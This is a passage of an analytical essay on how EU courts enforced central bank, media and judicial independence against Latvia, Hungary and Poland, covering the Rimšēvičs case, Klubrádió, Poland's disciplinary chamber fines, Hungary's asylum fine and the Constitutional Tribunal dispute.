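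On 20 December 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison, as The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023) reported. The court also confiscated property and banned him from public office for five years. According to the prosecution, as reported in LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča*, a shareholder of Trasta Komercbanka offered him a paid holiday in Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, in 2010 for help with the bank's regulator. It said he asked for €500,000 for further help in 2012 and received half, in cash, because he did not deliver everything the shareholders wanted. A construction businessman, Māris Martinsons, acted as go-between and received a five-year sentence.

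The Riga Regional Court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). Both men deny the charges. Rimšēvičs said he would appeal again, and prosecutors were waiting for the full judgment before deciding whether to appeal, so the conviction was not yet final.

Protecting central bank governors from removal has a real drawback. If Rimšēvičs's bribery conviction stands, the Court of Justice let a man who had taken bribes return to running a central bank and to a seat on the body that sets euro interest rates. His successor, Mārtiņš Kazaks, called the affair a major reputational blow for the bank and for Latvia, according to Baltic News' *Rimsevics case was a major reputational blow for central bank and Latvia*.

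Still, the judgment did not stop prosecutors from bringing him to trial within nine months. In November 2022 the Strasbourg court found that his detention of about 46 hours in 2018 had been lawful, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Arrest and detention of former central bank Governor for 46 hours*. Latvia also seems to have had evidence it could have used to defend the suspension. Its anti-corruption office had opened the case after two representatives of Trasta Komercbanka gave it information about the bribes. In September 2026 Rimšēvičs asked why the evidence that satisfied the Latvian courts had never gone to Luxembourg, according to nra.lv's *Arī otrās instances tiesa lemj, ka Rimšēvicam un Martinsonam jāsēž cietumā* (2026). He meant this as an attack on his conviction, but it is also a fair criticism of Latvia's defence of the suspension.

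Under the ECB's stricter standard, Latvia would normally have had to wait until the end of 2023 to suspend the governor, long after his term was over. The court's lower standard avoids that delay, but a government that controls its prosecutors could fabricate the "sufficient indications" that the standard requires, and the court does not decide whether the governor is guilty. Latvia produced no evidence, so the case did not show how closely the judges would examine a file that looked convincing.

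### Klubrádió's five years off the air

Rimšēvičs and Jóri were regulators who lost their posts, whereas Klubrádió, a commercial radio station critical of Orbán's government, was subject to a regulator's decisions. That regulator, Hungary's Media Council, allocates broadcasting frequencies. It is supposed to be independent, but parliament chooses its members and critics said Orbán loyalists filled it, according to Courthouse News.

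In 2014 Klubrádió signed a seven-year contract with the council, renewable for five years, to broadcast in Budapest on 92.9 MHz. The council refused to renew it because the station had twice broken a duty to report monthly on its broadcasting quotas. Hungarian media law treated this as a repeated infringement, which automatically ruled out renewal, even though Klubrádió had already paid fines for the breaches. The law also barred the station from applying for a temporary right to keep using a frequency.

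Klubrádió then applied in a new tender for the same frequency, and the council declared its application invalid. One reason was errors in the programme schedule, such as a five-minute discrepancy in the length of one programme, according to the Institute of European Media Law's *Annual ERA/EMR Conference on European Media Law 2026* (2026). Another reason was that the station's debts had exceeded its assets for five years. The station went off the air in February 2021 and has since broadcast only online, as Zaikova reports in *EU Court finds Hungary unlawfully closed independent radio station “Klubradio”*.

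On 26 February 2026 the Court of Justice upheld most of the Commission's complaints. The CJEU's *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026) summarises the reasoning. EU telecoms rules require states to allocate frequencies by objective, transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. The Court found it disproportionate to refuse renewal automatically for minor, formal breaches that the station had already corrected, and to reject its bid over schedule errors that could have been corrected without changing the bid's substance. The council also could not reject the bid because of the station's net worth, which the call for tenders had not mentioned. The council had taken far longer than the six weeks allowed to decide on renewal, and had started the tender too late to finish before the old contract expired.

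The court also found that Hungary had violated freedom of expression and information under Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Verfassungsblog's *The Frequencies of Freedom* (2026) notes that the judges rejected Hungary's defence that it had formally complied with the law, and that they examined how far the decisions could silence the station. It adds that the court had rarely carried out a full analysis of media freedom before.

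To win, the Commission needed to show only that the Media Council's decisions were out of proportion to the faults. It did not have to prove that Fidesz controlled the council or that the council meant to silence a critic. This makes a case easier to prove when a government has captured a regulator, because motives are hard to document. But the judgment dealt with the council's decisions and Hungary's media law, and left the council's members in place to make the next decision.

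The judgment came five years after Klubrádió went off the air. The Commission took up the matter in 2021 and decided in July 2022 to sue, and the court registered the case in 2023. An advocate general agreed with the Commission on most points in April 2025, and the judges ruled ten months later. No interim measure put the station back on 92.9 MHz. If its licence had been renewed in February 2021, the five-year renewal would have expired in the month of the judgment.

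As in Jóri's case, the court declared a breach and left Hungary to decide how to comply. The judgment did not give Klubrádió its frequency back. Orbán lost the election about six weeks later, and the duty to comply passed to Magyar's government. Orbán's government had also asked the Court of Justice to annul a 2024 EU regulation that sets a common framework for media services. That case was still pending in January 2026, according to Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026).

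### How rarely EU law allows annulment

The direct action in Article 14.2 covers only one officeholder in each member state, the central bank governor. Other regulators have gained similar legal protection without the remedy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, gives members of data protection authorities terms of at least four years. In almost the same words that protect governors, it allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. But a commissioner in Jóri's position today would still have to go to a national court, which could refer a question to the Court of Justice, or hope that the Commission sued.

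The EU protects some of its own officials more strongly than national ones. No government can dismiss a member of the ECB's Executive Board or the European Data Protection Supervisor. Only the Court of Justice can remove them early, at the request of EU institutions, so they keep their posts while the court considers the evidence. Rimšēvičs, by contrast, had to challenge a ban that had already taken effect.

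States accepted the exception for governors because each governor helps to run a currency that other countries share. They have no comparable stake in who heads another country's data protection authority or which radio station broadcasts in its capital, and they would probably resist letting a foreign court cancel such decisions. It is also uncertain whether the exception covers a clause of constitutional rank like the one Hungary used to remove Jóri, because Latvia had used an administrative decision against its governor. The court described the governor's lawsuit as one against "an act of national law", which seems broad enough to include such a clause, but no governor has yet tested this.

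## Daily fines over Poland's disciplinary chamber for judges

The Court of Justice fined Poland for disobeying an order to suspend a new system for disciplining judges. It imposed no fine over Jóri, Rimšēvičs or Klubrádió. Poland's fine started at €1 million a day, ran for 579 days and cost the country more than half a billion euros. During that time, Poland abolished the Supreme Court disciplinary chamber at the centre of the dispute, but it then set up another chamber and left much of the rest of the system in force.

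### A Portuguese pay cut

To sue a country over how it disciplines its judges, the Commission needs a rule of EU law that the country has broken. The Court of Justice found such a rule in a dispute about judges' pay. Portugal had temporarily cut public salaries from 2014 to reduce its budget deficit, and a judges' union challenged the cut on behalf of members at the Court of Auditors, which checks public spending. Portugal's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether the cut infringed judicial independence.

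In *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses* (case C-64/16), decided on 27 February 2018, the EU Court of Justice relied on Article 19 of the EU treaty, which requires member states to ensure effective legal protection in the fields EU law covers. National courts apply most EU law, and only an independent court can protect people effectively. So any national court that may have to rule on EU law must be independent, even if the dispute in front of it has nothing to do with EU law. Almost every ordinary court may face a question of EU law, so the rule covers nearly the whole judiciary of every member state.

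The judges' union lost because the pay cut was modest and temporary and also applied to politicians and civil servants. The ruling required nothing of Portugal, so no government had an immediate reason to resist it. Poland later objected that the EU had no say in how it organised its courts. The court answered that states may organise their own courts but must comply with EU law when they do. Poland's objection has some force, since Article 19 was probably not written with disciplinary chambers in mind. But if the court had accepted it, a government could have taken over the judges who apply EU law without breaching EU law.

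### The chamber and the law of December 2019

Law and Justice created the disciplinary chamber with a law of December 2017, in the same overhaul that lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges. The chamber had its own budget and paid its members about 40% more than other Supreme Court judges. Judges already on the Supreme Court could not transfer to it, so the National Council of the Judiciary nominated all its members, after parliament had taken over choosing the judges who sat on that council.

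In November 2019 the Court of Justice, answering questions from Poland's Supreme Court, explained how to test whether such a body is independent. The Supreme Court applied the test on 5 December and concluded that the disciplinary chamber was not a court under EU law. On 20 December the lower house of parliament passed what critics called the muzzle law. It barred courts from examining whether another judge's appointment was lawful and made any attempt to do so a disciplinary offence. Only one other new chamber of the Supreme Court, whose members were selected through the same council, could hear objections to a judge's independence. The law also required judges to declare which associations they belonged to.

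The disciplinary chamber gained the power to decide whether prosecutors could charge or detain a judge. In April 2020 the Court of Justice, in an earlier case, ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's disciplinary work. The chamber kept lifting judges' immunity, on the view that immunity cases were not disciplinary. In November 2020 it lifted the immunity of Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge who had let journalists hear him give his reasons in a politically sensitive case. It also suspended him and cut his pay.

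### From the first letter to the daily fine

The Commission sent its letter of formal notice about the 2019 law on 29 April 2020, ten weeks after the law took effect, and its reasoned opinion on 30 October. It then had to repeat both steps to add a complaint about the chamber's continued handling of immunity cases, because it cannot raise in court a complaint that it left out of the letters. It filed the action, case C-204/21, on 1 April 2021, eleven months after the first letter. The judgment came more than two years later.

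Interim measures are meant to cover that gap. The Commission can ask for them once it has filed its case, and the court's vice-president usually decides alone. To grant them, the vice-president must find that the complaint looks well founded at first sight, that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighs the harm to the state from having its law suspended.

On 14 July 2021 the vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's power over judges' immunity and the effects of the decisions it had already taken. Poland also had to suspend the ban on checking whether a court is independent, and the disciplinary charges against judges who did so. In August the government told the Commission that it would abolish the chamber. The chamber kept working, and in September the Commission asked for a fine.

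The treaty article on interim measures does not mention fines. The court claimed the power to impose them in November 2017, when it threatened to fine Poland at least €100,000 a day if it kept logging in the Białowieża forest. Poland stopped logging, but in September 2021 the court did fine it €500,000 a day for refusing to halt lignite mining at Turów, near the Czech border. On 27 October the court fined Poland €1 million a day over the disciplinary chamber, counted from 3 November, when Poland received the order.

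### Half the fine for part of the order

On 9 June 2022, after seven months of fines, the Polish parliament passed a law abolishing the chamber, effective 15 July. Poland did not ask the court to revoke or change the fine until 10 March 2023 (Zsiros, *Poland's daily €1m fine over controversial judicial reforms halved*). On 21 April, the court's vice-president cut it to €500,000 a day.

The order credited Poland with closing the chamber, giving judges better remedies against the chamber's decisions, and making it easier for courts to check whether another court was independent. But according to Bion, in *European Court of Justice reduces daily penalty payment imposed on Warsaw*, Poland had not immediately suspended the effects of decisions letting prosecutors charge or arrest judges. It also had not shown that it had ended the ban on questioning a court's independence, or the disciplinary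 proceedings for breaking that ban.

On 5 June 2023 the court ruled for the Commission, finding that the 2019 law breached EU law. The law's requirement that judges declare their memberships also breached the rules on private life. The daily fine stopped that day, whether or not Poland had complied, because it enforced an interim order that lapsed with the final judgment. To have Poland fined for ignoring the judgment, the Commission would have had to start a second case.

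### €556 million and €320 million

Reports of the affair often give €320 million as the price Poland paid, but that sum covers only the later part of the fine.

| Period | Days | Daily rate | Fine | Challenged in court by Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2021 to 14 July 2022 | 254 | €1 million | €254 million | No |
| 15 July 2022 to 20 April 2023 | 280 | €1 million | €280 million | Yes |
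| 21 April to 4 June 2023 | 45 | €500,000 | €22.5 million | Yes |
| Total | 579 | | €556.5 million | |

Poland argued that its new law had removed the reason for the fine, so it contested only the deductions for the period after the law took effect. The fine for that period comes to €302.5 million. The General Court's ruling of 5 February 2025 concerned about €320.2 million, including default interest, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025). The interest must therefore have been close to €18 million. Adam Szłapka, then Poland's Europe minister, put the cost at €500 million, which is closer to the full fine.

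The General Court rejected all of Poland's arguments. It held that neither the new law nor a ruling by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal against the court's measures could cancel the debt. Poland had also argued that the Commission should at least have halved the fine from July 2022, when the chamber closed. The General Court held that the cut applied only from the day the vice-president made it, and that the Commission had to collect the full amount until then. On these figures, halving the fine from July 2022 would have saved Poland €140 million before interest. Poland might have saved some of that by asking for the cut before March 2023.

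The Tusk government appealed, and the Court of Justice scheduled the case for 8 September 2026, according to the court's *Hearing*. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. Poland's prospects look poor, because the court rejected its appeal over the Turów fine in January 2026.

Poland and the Czech Republic had settled the Turów dispute in February 2022, and Poland claimed that the settlement cancelled the €68.5 million in fines it already owed. Advocate General Kokott sided with Poland, but the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed its appeal. The court held that a judge may lift such a fine for the future but may not cancel or change it for the past (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026)). That leaves little room to halve a fine retroactively.

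### How the Commission collects, and from whom

Poland never paid the fine voluntarily, so the Commission deducted it, with interest, from EU payments due to Poland. The Commission first collected a court-imposed fine this way in February 2022, in the Turów case. Before then, it had used deductions to recover other debts that member states owed the EU budget (Kawczyńska 2024, *Potrącenie kar pieniężnych związanych z niewykonaniem przez Polskę środków tymczasowych*). The General Court approved the use of deductions to collect fines in May 2024.

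Offsetting takes effect automatically, so the Polish finance ministry did not have to transfer anything and the Polish courts had no chance to block the payment. The Commission also has little discretion, since the General Court held that it was "obliged to ensure recovery of that amount in full". This protects the fine from political bargaining, but it also means that only the court, not the Commission, can reward a government for partial compliance.

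Law and Justice was still in power when Poland challenged the six deductions, as Notes from Poland (2025) reports, so the Commission had already taken the money before Tusk became prime minister in December 2023. He inherited the gap in public finances and a lawsuit he was likely to lose, and Eunews, an Italian news site, described the deductions as a burden that Law and Justice had left for his government. Although that government had been elected to restore the courts, it argued in Luxembourg that Poland should get back money it had lost for damaging them. Tusk's Europe minister said Law and Justice was entirely to blame, while promising to appeal.

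The state owes the fines whoever governs, but there is a case for forgiving them after a change of government. The Court of Justice describes such fines as preventive, not punitive, and it is hard to see what collecting them from Tusk's government could prevent. But if a new government could have old fines cancelled, every government would have reason to expect that its own fines could be cancelled later.

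### What the replacement chamber changed

The June 2022 law replaced the disciplinary chamber with a Chamber of Professional Liability. Officials draw the names of 33 existing Supreme Court judges by lot, and the President of Poland picks eleven of them as members. That is an improvement on a body made up entirely of new appointees, but the president still chooses from the names drawn, and these can include judges who reached the Supreme Court through the reorganised National Council of the Judiciary. The law also introduced an "impartiality test", which lets a party ask a court to examine whether a particular judge is independent.

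The change mattered a great deal to some judges. In November 2022, while Law and Justice was still in office, the new chamber ended Tuleya's suspension. Unlike Baka and Jóri, he got his post back, although he had lost two years of work since the old chamber suspended him.

Tusk moved fast to undo the overhaul, according to Liboreiro in *EU court upholds €320 million fine against Poland over controversial judicial reform*, but the replacement chamber was still sitting in August 2026. That month a Supreme Court judge, Grzegorz Żmij, asked to be excused from a case about the impartiality test. The chamber's president, Maria Szczepaniec, refused because she reasoned that a July ruling by the Court of Justice could not replace Polish statutes, as Starużyk (2026) reports in *Złamała decyzję unijnego trybunału?*. By then Poland had lost more than half a billion euros over its refusal to let judges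 apply EU standards of independence, and the head of the chamber it created in response was still putting national statute first.

### Fines, blocked money and the retirement cases

The daily fine may not have been the only reason Poland closed the old chamber, because the government also had much more money at stake. Parliament passed the June 2022 law eight days after the Commission approved Poland's plan for spending its share of the EU's pandemic recovery money, on condition that Poland abolish the chamber. The entire fine was about 0.4% of the €137 billion in recovery and regional funds that, by Liboreiro's account, the EU released after Tusk promised to restore the rule of law.

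The Turów fine, which had no blocked money attached, did not stop the mining on any of the 137 days it ran. Blocked money therefore seems the more likely cause, though nobody can separate the two with certainty. The court orders still contributed, because they identified the chamber as unlawful and gave the Commission a specific demand to attach to the money.

The Court of Justice had got quicker results when governments forced judges into early retirement. The Commission challenged the Hungarian cut in judges' retirement age that Baka had opposed, arguing age discrimination because C-64/16 had not yet been decided. The court ruled against Hungary on 6 November 2012, five months after the Commission sued. Hungary's own Constitutional Court had already struck the rule down in July. A 2013 law let the judges return, but many took compensation, and those who had headed courts generally found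 their posts filled. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age for its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which affected 27 of 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf. The Commission sued on 2 October, and on 19 October the Court of Justice's vice-president ordered Poland to let them resume their posts. They returned to work within days, and parliament repealed the rule before the end of the year. Poland was not fined. The judgment came in June 2019. The Polish judges had been out for three and a half months, and the order could restore them because their offices still existed and the government had not yet filled them all. With the disciplinary chamber, Poland had to dismantle a working institution, and the order came more than three years after the law creating it took effect.

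### Hungary's asylum fine

Hungary's dispute with the court over asylum, though unrelated to judges' posts, is the longest test so far of whether a daily fine can eventually make a government comply. This fine came more slowly, after two judgments. In December 2020 the court found that Hungary was denying people a real chance to apply for asylum and was removing migrants unlawfully. Hungary did not comply, and on 13 June 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day, far more than the Commission had asked for.

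The Hungarian rules kept most asylum seekers from applying inside the country. They first had to go to the Hungarian consulate in Belgrade, which turned almost all of them away, according to *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU* (Zsiros, 2026). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, cited in *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter* (Bódog, 2026), says that since 2017 police have also sent any foreigner without papers to Serbia, even people who arrived by air or through Romania, with no individual examination and no appeal.

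Orbán's government refused to pay, and in September 2024, after Hungary missed its second deadline, the Commission began deducting the lump sum from Hungary's EU funds (JURIST's *European Commission to collect €200M fine from Hungary for migrant policy breaches* (2024)). In a Christmas invitation to foreign tourists, quoted by the Bulgarian news site Fakti, Orbán wrote that Hungary would pay €1 million a day for safety because that was better than living in fear. In December 2025 his justice minister, Bence Tuzson, announced a lawsuit against the Court of Justice over the fine, arguing that Hungary had already changed its rules after the 2020 ruling (The European Conservative's *Hungary Launches Damages Action Against EU Court Over “Unprecedented” Migration Fine* (2025)).

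Magyar's government first seemed ready to comply. On 11 May 2026 Anita Orbán, the incoming foreign minister and no relation of the former prime minister, told parliament that Hungary would allow asylum applications at the border to end the fine (Brussels Signal, *Hungary's new Government breaks with Orbán-era border defence*, 2026). By July Magyar was calling the judgment "over-politicised". He wanted the money back, and pointed out that the EU's next seven-year budget needs Hungary's vote. His argument that other governments now want equally harsh border policies fairly describes European politics, but it does not answer the court's complaint, which is about procedure.

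Rónay (2026), in *Napi 364 millióval Orbán csapdájában*, a commentary in the daily Népszava, points out that Hungary could keep its border fence, so long as people can lodge a claim, stay while they appeal and receive an individual decision before the police remove them. Rónay thinks Magyar fears how Fidesz would use any concession on migration. In early September the government extended until 31 December the "crisis situation caused by mass immigration", a legal state that Orbán's government introduced in 2015.

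That date may offer a way out. Hungary's government and the Commission were considering whether letting two temporary migration laws lapse would satisfy the court, though experts doubted it (Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026)). The two sides cannot agree between themselves to waive the fine. A Commission spokesperson said on 4 September that it came from a court judgment, so Hungary and the court had to work out what could be done (ma.hu's *Uniós szóvivő* (2026)).

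In November Magyar said he wanted an agreement before the end of the year. On 2 December Márton Hajdu, a member of parliament for Tisza, said the Commission could soon end the fine, but the Commission insisted on full compliance with the court's rulings (Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026)). By then the total had passed €1.1 billion, about twice what Poland lost over its judges, with roughly €200 million of it added under Magyar.

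## Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and the judgments it refused to accept

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal decides whether statutes and treaties comply with the Polish constitution, so whoever controls it can obtain a ruling that a European judgment has no force in Poland. The Tribunal issued three such rulings in 2021, while Law and Justice was in power. The Court of Justice found two of them unlawful in December 2025, but a year later Poland still had no constitutional court that both its government and its president recognised.

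### Three judges for seats already filled

The Tribunal has 15 seats. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects each judge for a single nine-year term, and the judge then takes an oath before the President of Poland. Five terms were due to end soon after the October 2015 parliamentary election, three in early November and two in December. The outgoing majority, led by the centrist Civic Platform, passed a law that let it fill all five seats, and elected five judges just before the election. It had the right to fill the three November seats, but not the two December seats, which the next parliament was entitled to fill.

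President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, did not swear in any of the five. Law and Justice won the parliamentary election, and on 2 December the new Sejm elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them overnight. On 3 December the Tribunal, where judges elected by earlier parliaments still had the majority, upheld the October election of judges to the three November seats and held that the president had to swear those judges in. He never did, and three Law and Justice appointees kept seats that parliament had lawfully given to others.

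For a year the Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, refused to let the three disputed judges hear cases. The government in turn refused to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings, despite a critical Venice Commission opinion in 2016. After Rzepliński's term ended that December, Julia Przyłębska, a new judge whose seat nobody disputed, became acting head. She let the three sit and called a meeting for the same day to nominate a permanent president. Eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote because a fifteenth was absent, according to the CJEU's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025). The six who voted included the three disputed judges, and Duda appointed Przyłębska.

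Law and Justice thus gained control of the Tribunal without dismissing anyone. It later moved two of its active politicians, Krystyna Pawłowicz and Stanisław Piotrowicz, straight from parliament to the bench (Review of Democracy, *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026).

### What "established by law" means in Strasbourg

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial "tribunal established by law". The Strasbourg court set the test for "established by law" in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), after Iceland's justice minister had put four candidates of her own choice on a new appeal court in place of four whom an expert committee had ranked higher. The court asks whether an appointment manifestly broke national law, whether the broken rule was fundamental to the appointment procedure, and whether the national courts effectively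 examined the breach and put it right. Minor breaches do not count, so a losing party cannot reopen a case over a small flaw in the judge's appointment.

A company that grows turf complained to the Tribunal about rules limiting its compensation for damage wild game had done to its land. In 2017 a five-judge panel threw out the complaint. One of the five, Mariusz Muszyński, held a disputed seat. In *Xero Flor v. Poland*, decided on 7 May 2021, the Strasbourg court found that his presence on the panel had denied the company a tribunal established by law. The first two questions were easy, because the Tribunal's own rulings of December 2015 had established the breach, and the breach concerned who had the right to elect the judge. No Polish court could remedy it, because only the Tribunal had authority over the question, and by then it had approved the three judges' status.

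The next cases concerned the reorganised National Council of the Judiciary. In *Reczkowicz v. Poland* (July 2021), a barrister challenged the disciplinary chamber that had upheld her suspension. The court held that the chamber was not a tribunal established by law, because the legislature and the executive could influence every appointment made through the new council. That reasoning applied much more widely than *Xero Flor*, since about 3,000 judges were appointed through the new council. *Grzęda v. Poland* (March 2022) was closer to Baka's case, because Parliament had ended Jan Grzęda's four-year term on the old council by statute and no court could hear his complaint. The Grand Chamber found a violation of his right of access to a court by sixteen votes to one.

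In 2011 Lech Wałęsa, the former president, won a final judgment against a man who had accused him of collaborating with the communist secret police. Ten years later a new chamber of the Supreme Court, staffed through the council, overturned it at the request of Zbigniew Ziobro, who was both justice minister and prosecutor general. In November 2023 the Strasbourg court ruled for Wałęsa and made his case a pilot judgment, a procedure in which the court tells the state to fix the cause of many similar complaints and puts the others on hold in the meantime. Poland had a year to comply, later extended by a second year, and the extended deadline passed in November 2025.

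Poland missed both deadlines. Almost 500 similar complaints were pending when the court gave the pilot judgment. By 10 December 2025 the total arising from Poland's rule-of-law crisis was 1,222, according to Jakub Jaraczewski and Laurent Pech in Verfassungsblog's *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026). When they wrote in January 2026, Poland had still not carried out the pilot judgment, though its government by then wanted to comply, unlike Hungary's in Baka's case.

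### The Tribunal's replies in 2021

The Tribunal's first ruling against the EU came after the Supreme Court's disciplinary chamber asked whether Poland was bound by the Court of Justice's April 2020 order against the chamber. On 14 July 2021 the Tribunal ruled that Poland was not bound, because the EU had no power to order interim measures about the organisation of Polish courts. On the same day the Court of Justice's vice-president issued the second order, and Poland's breach of it led to the daily fine.

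Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki requested the second ruling. Twelve judges heard the case, according to the Constitutional Tribunal's *Assessment of the conformity to the Polish Constitution of selected provisions* (2021), including all three who then held the disputed seats. On 7 October the majority held that parts of the EU treaties conflict with the constitution if they let EU bodies act outside the powers Poland has given them. It said the same of Article 19, insofar as it lets Polish courts check whether another judge's appointment was lawful. Bogdanowicz (2021), in *Legal opinion on the legal consequences of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruling*, found the ruling "fundamentally convergent" with the prime minister's request.

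The part about appointments did the most damage in practice because it gave constitutional backing to the muzzle law's ban on judges questioning a colleague's appointment.

On 24 November the Tribunal responded to Xero Flor by holding, at Ziobro's request, that Article 6 of the Convention breaches the constitution insofar as it treats the Tribunal as a "tribunal" and lets the Strasbourg court assess how Poland elects the Tribunal's members. The Tribunal had in effect decided an appeal against a judgment about itself. In March 2022 it extended the ruling to Strasbourg's judgments on other Polish judges. The Tribunal's rulings are final under the constitution and bind everyone in Poland, so a government that wished to ignore Luxembourg or Strasbourg could now say that Polish law required it to.

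### The sovereignty argument

*The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, by Kida and Romanowski, makes the fullest case for the Tribunal. The paper is openly partisan, and Marcin Romanowski was a deputy justice minister under Law and Justice, but several of its points deserve an answer.

The Tribunal's main argument is that the EU has only the powers its members have conferred on it, and that Poland conferred them under a constitution that is, by its own terms, the supreme law. In the Tribunal's view, Poland never gave the EU power over the structure of its courts, still less the composition of its constitutional court. If the Court of Justice alone decides how far EU powers reach, it can enlarge them, and Polish voters have no way to stop it.

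Other constitutional courts have reasoned similarly. The Tribunal itself had also held in 2005, long before Law and Justice controlled it, that the constitution remained supreme after Poland joined the EU. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in May 2020, declaring that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Commission opened a case against Germany over the ruling and closed it within six months, after the German government gave assurances.

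Kida and Romanowski argue that the outgoing majority caused the dispute over the 2015 appointments by trying to fill all five seats. Under a Polish custom called discontinuity, a new parliament starts afresh on business its predecessor left unfinished. In their view, the new Sejm could therefore hold the election again, because the October judges had not taken their oaths. They add that the Tribunal can review legal rules but not individual acts such as an election, and that it said so in January 2016, when it declined to examine the December resolutions.

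The point about the outgoing majority is fair for the two December seats, and the Tribunal accepted it in 2015. It does not apply to the other three. The Tribunal had upheld the law under which the old Sejm filled those seats, and had held that the president must swear in judges whom parliament has elected. On that view, the election was complete before the oath, so the new Sejm had nothing to restart. Otherwise a president could cancel any election to the Tribunal by delaying the oath until the next parliament.

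The broader claim about sovereignty is harder to dismiss. Advocate General Dean Spielmann answered it in his opinion for the Court of Justice, which Wojciech Sadurski quotes in Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025). Spielmann wrote that nobody can force a state to join the EU, but one that has freely joined must respect the "rules of the game", which include the Union's values. If each of 27 constitutional courts could decide which judgments of the Court of Justice to accept, members would no longer share the same law. But this leaves the Court of Justice to judge the limits of its own powers, and a state that dislikes the result can only leave the EU or seek a treaty change, which every other member must accept.

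The comparison with Germany's constitutional court is a weaker defence of the Tribunal than its defenders suggest, because nobody doubts that the German judges lawfully hold their seats or that they can rule against their own government. Jaraczewski and Pech argue that the captured Tribunal was breaking the Polish constitution as well as EU law, so the dispute was never really about whether EU law outranks the constitution.

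### What the Court of Justice held

The Commission sued in case C-448/23 on 17 July 2023, 21 months after the October ruling. Law and Justice then lost power and Tusk's government admitted the breaches, but the case continued. The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's action in full on 18 December 2025, 29 months after the Commission sued. This was the fifth infringement judgment against Poland over the independence of its judges.

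On primacy, the court held that the Tribunal had broken EU law by denying Polish courts the power to review judicial appointments and by rejecting interim measures. National courts cannot decide for themselves how far the EU's powers extend. If they have doubts, they can refer a question about EU law to the Court of Justice, whose answer is final.

The EU treaty requires the Union to respect each member's national identity, including its basic constitutional structures. The Court of Justice ruled that Poland cannot use this clause to escape the rule of law and judicial independence, since these belong to the EU's own identity and Poland accepted them when it joined. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads the judgment as addressed to constitutional courts in general. Jaraczewski and Pech suspect that its long passages on the primacy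 of EU law were aimed chiefly at Germany's constitutional court.

The court found that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because the appointments of the three judges in December 2015 and of Przyłębska a year later had broken fundamental rules of Polish law. This finding covered the whole institution, whereas the Strasbourg court had examined only the panels on which the irregular judges sat.

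The court did not say what its judgment meant for the rulings the Tribunal had issued since 2016, including the 2020 decision that almost banned abortion. Jaraczewski and Pech think an earlier judgment, of September 2025, implies that courts must treat such rulings as void in disputes that involve EU law. They also criticize the court for first examining the 2021 rulings as though a real court had made them, and only then deciding that the Tribunal was not one. They find it hard to tell whether that finding applies to Bogdan Święczkowski, who succeeded Przyłębska in December 2024, because the court examined her appointment in such detail.

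Reactions in Poland split along party lines. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) quotes the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, saying that the judgment "obliges the state to take action", while the former Law and Justice prime minister Beata Szydło called it a usurpation. The judgment imposed no fine, and seeking one in a second case would mean fining a government for not repairing a court it wanted to repair.

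### A government that could not legislate

Tusk's coalition had a majority in the Sejm, but not the three fifths of votes needed to override a presidential veto or the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. On 6 March 2024 the Sejm passed a resolution declaring that the Tribunal in its existing form no longer performed its constitutional functions and that Poland needed to create the court anew. The resolution did not need the president's signature, but it was not a statute and could not remove any judges.

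Later that year parliament passed two bills to reform the Tribunal, including limits on politicians becoming judges. Duda sent the bills to the Tribunal for review rather than vetoing them, and the Tribunal found them unconstitutional. A constitutional amendment to rebuild the court failed for lack of votes. Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda in 2025, made clear he would not sign any bill on the rule of law.

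The government's remaining option was to ignore the Tribunal. It stopped publishing the rulings, as Law and Justice had done in 2016, and parliament cut the money for the judges' salaries. The government disregarded decisions against its takeover of public media, its choice of chief prosecutor and its early dismissal of court presidents. The two European courts had given it good grounds to distrust the Tribunal. But for more than two years nobody could obtain a ruling on the constitution that the government would obey, even when there was real doubt about whether a measure was legal.

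Not all courts accepted this. On 18 November 2026 three chambers of the Supreme Court resolved that the Tribunal's rulings are valid even if the government does not publish them, according to Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026). One of those chambers had overturned Wałęsa's judgment.

### Two leaderships in late 2026

The coalition at first left vacancies on the Tribunal unfilled because it thought new judges would lend the Tribunal legitimacy. It changed course in March 2026, and by September the Sejm had elected eight judges, enough for a majority on the 15-member Tribunal. President Nawrocki swore in three and refused to swear in the other five, citing their qualifications or the way the Sejm had elected them. President Duda had kept elected judges off the bench in the same way in 2015.

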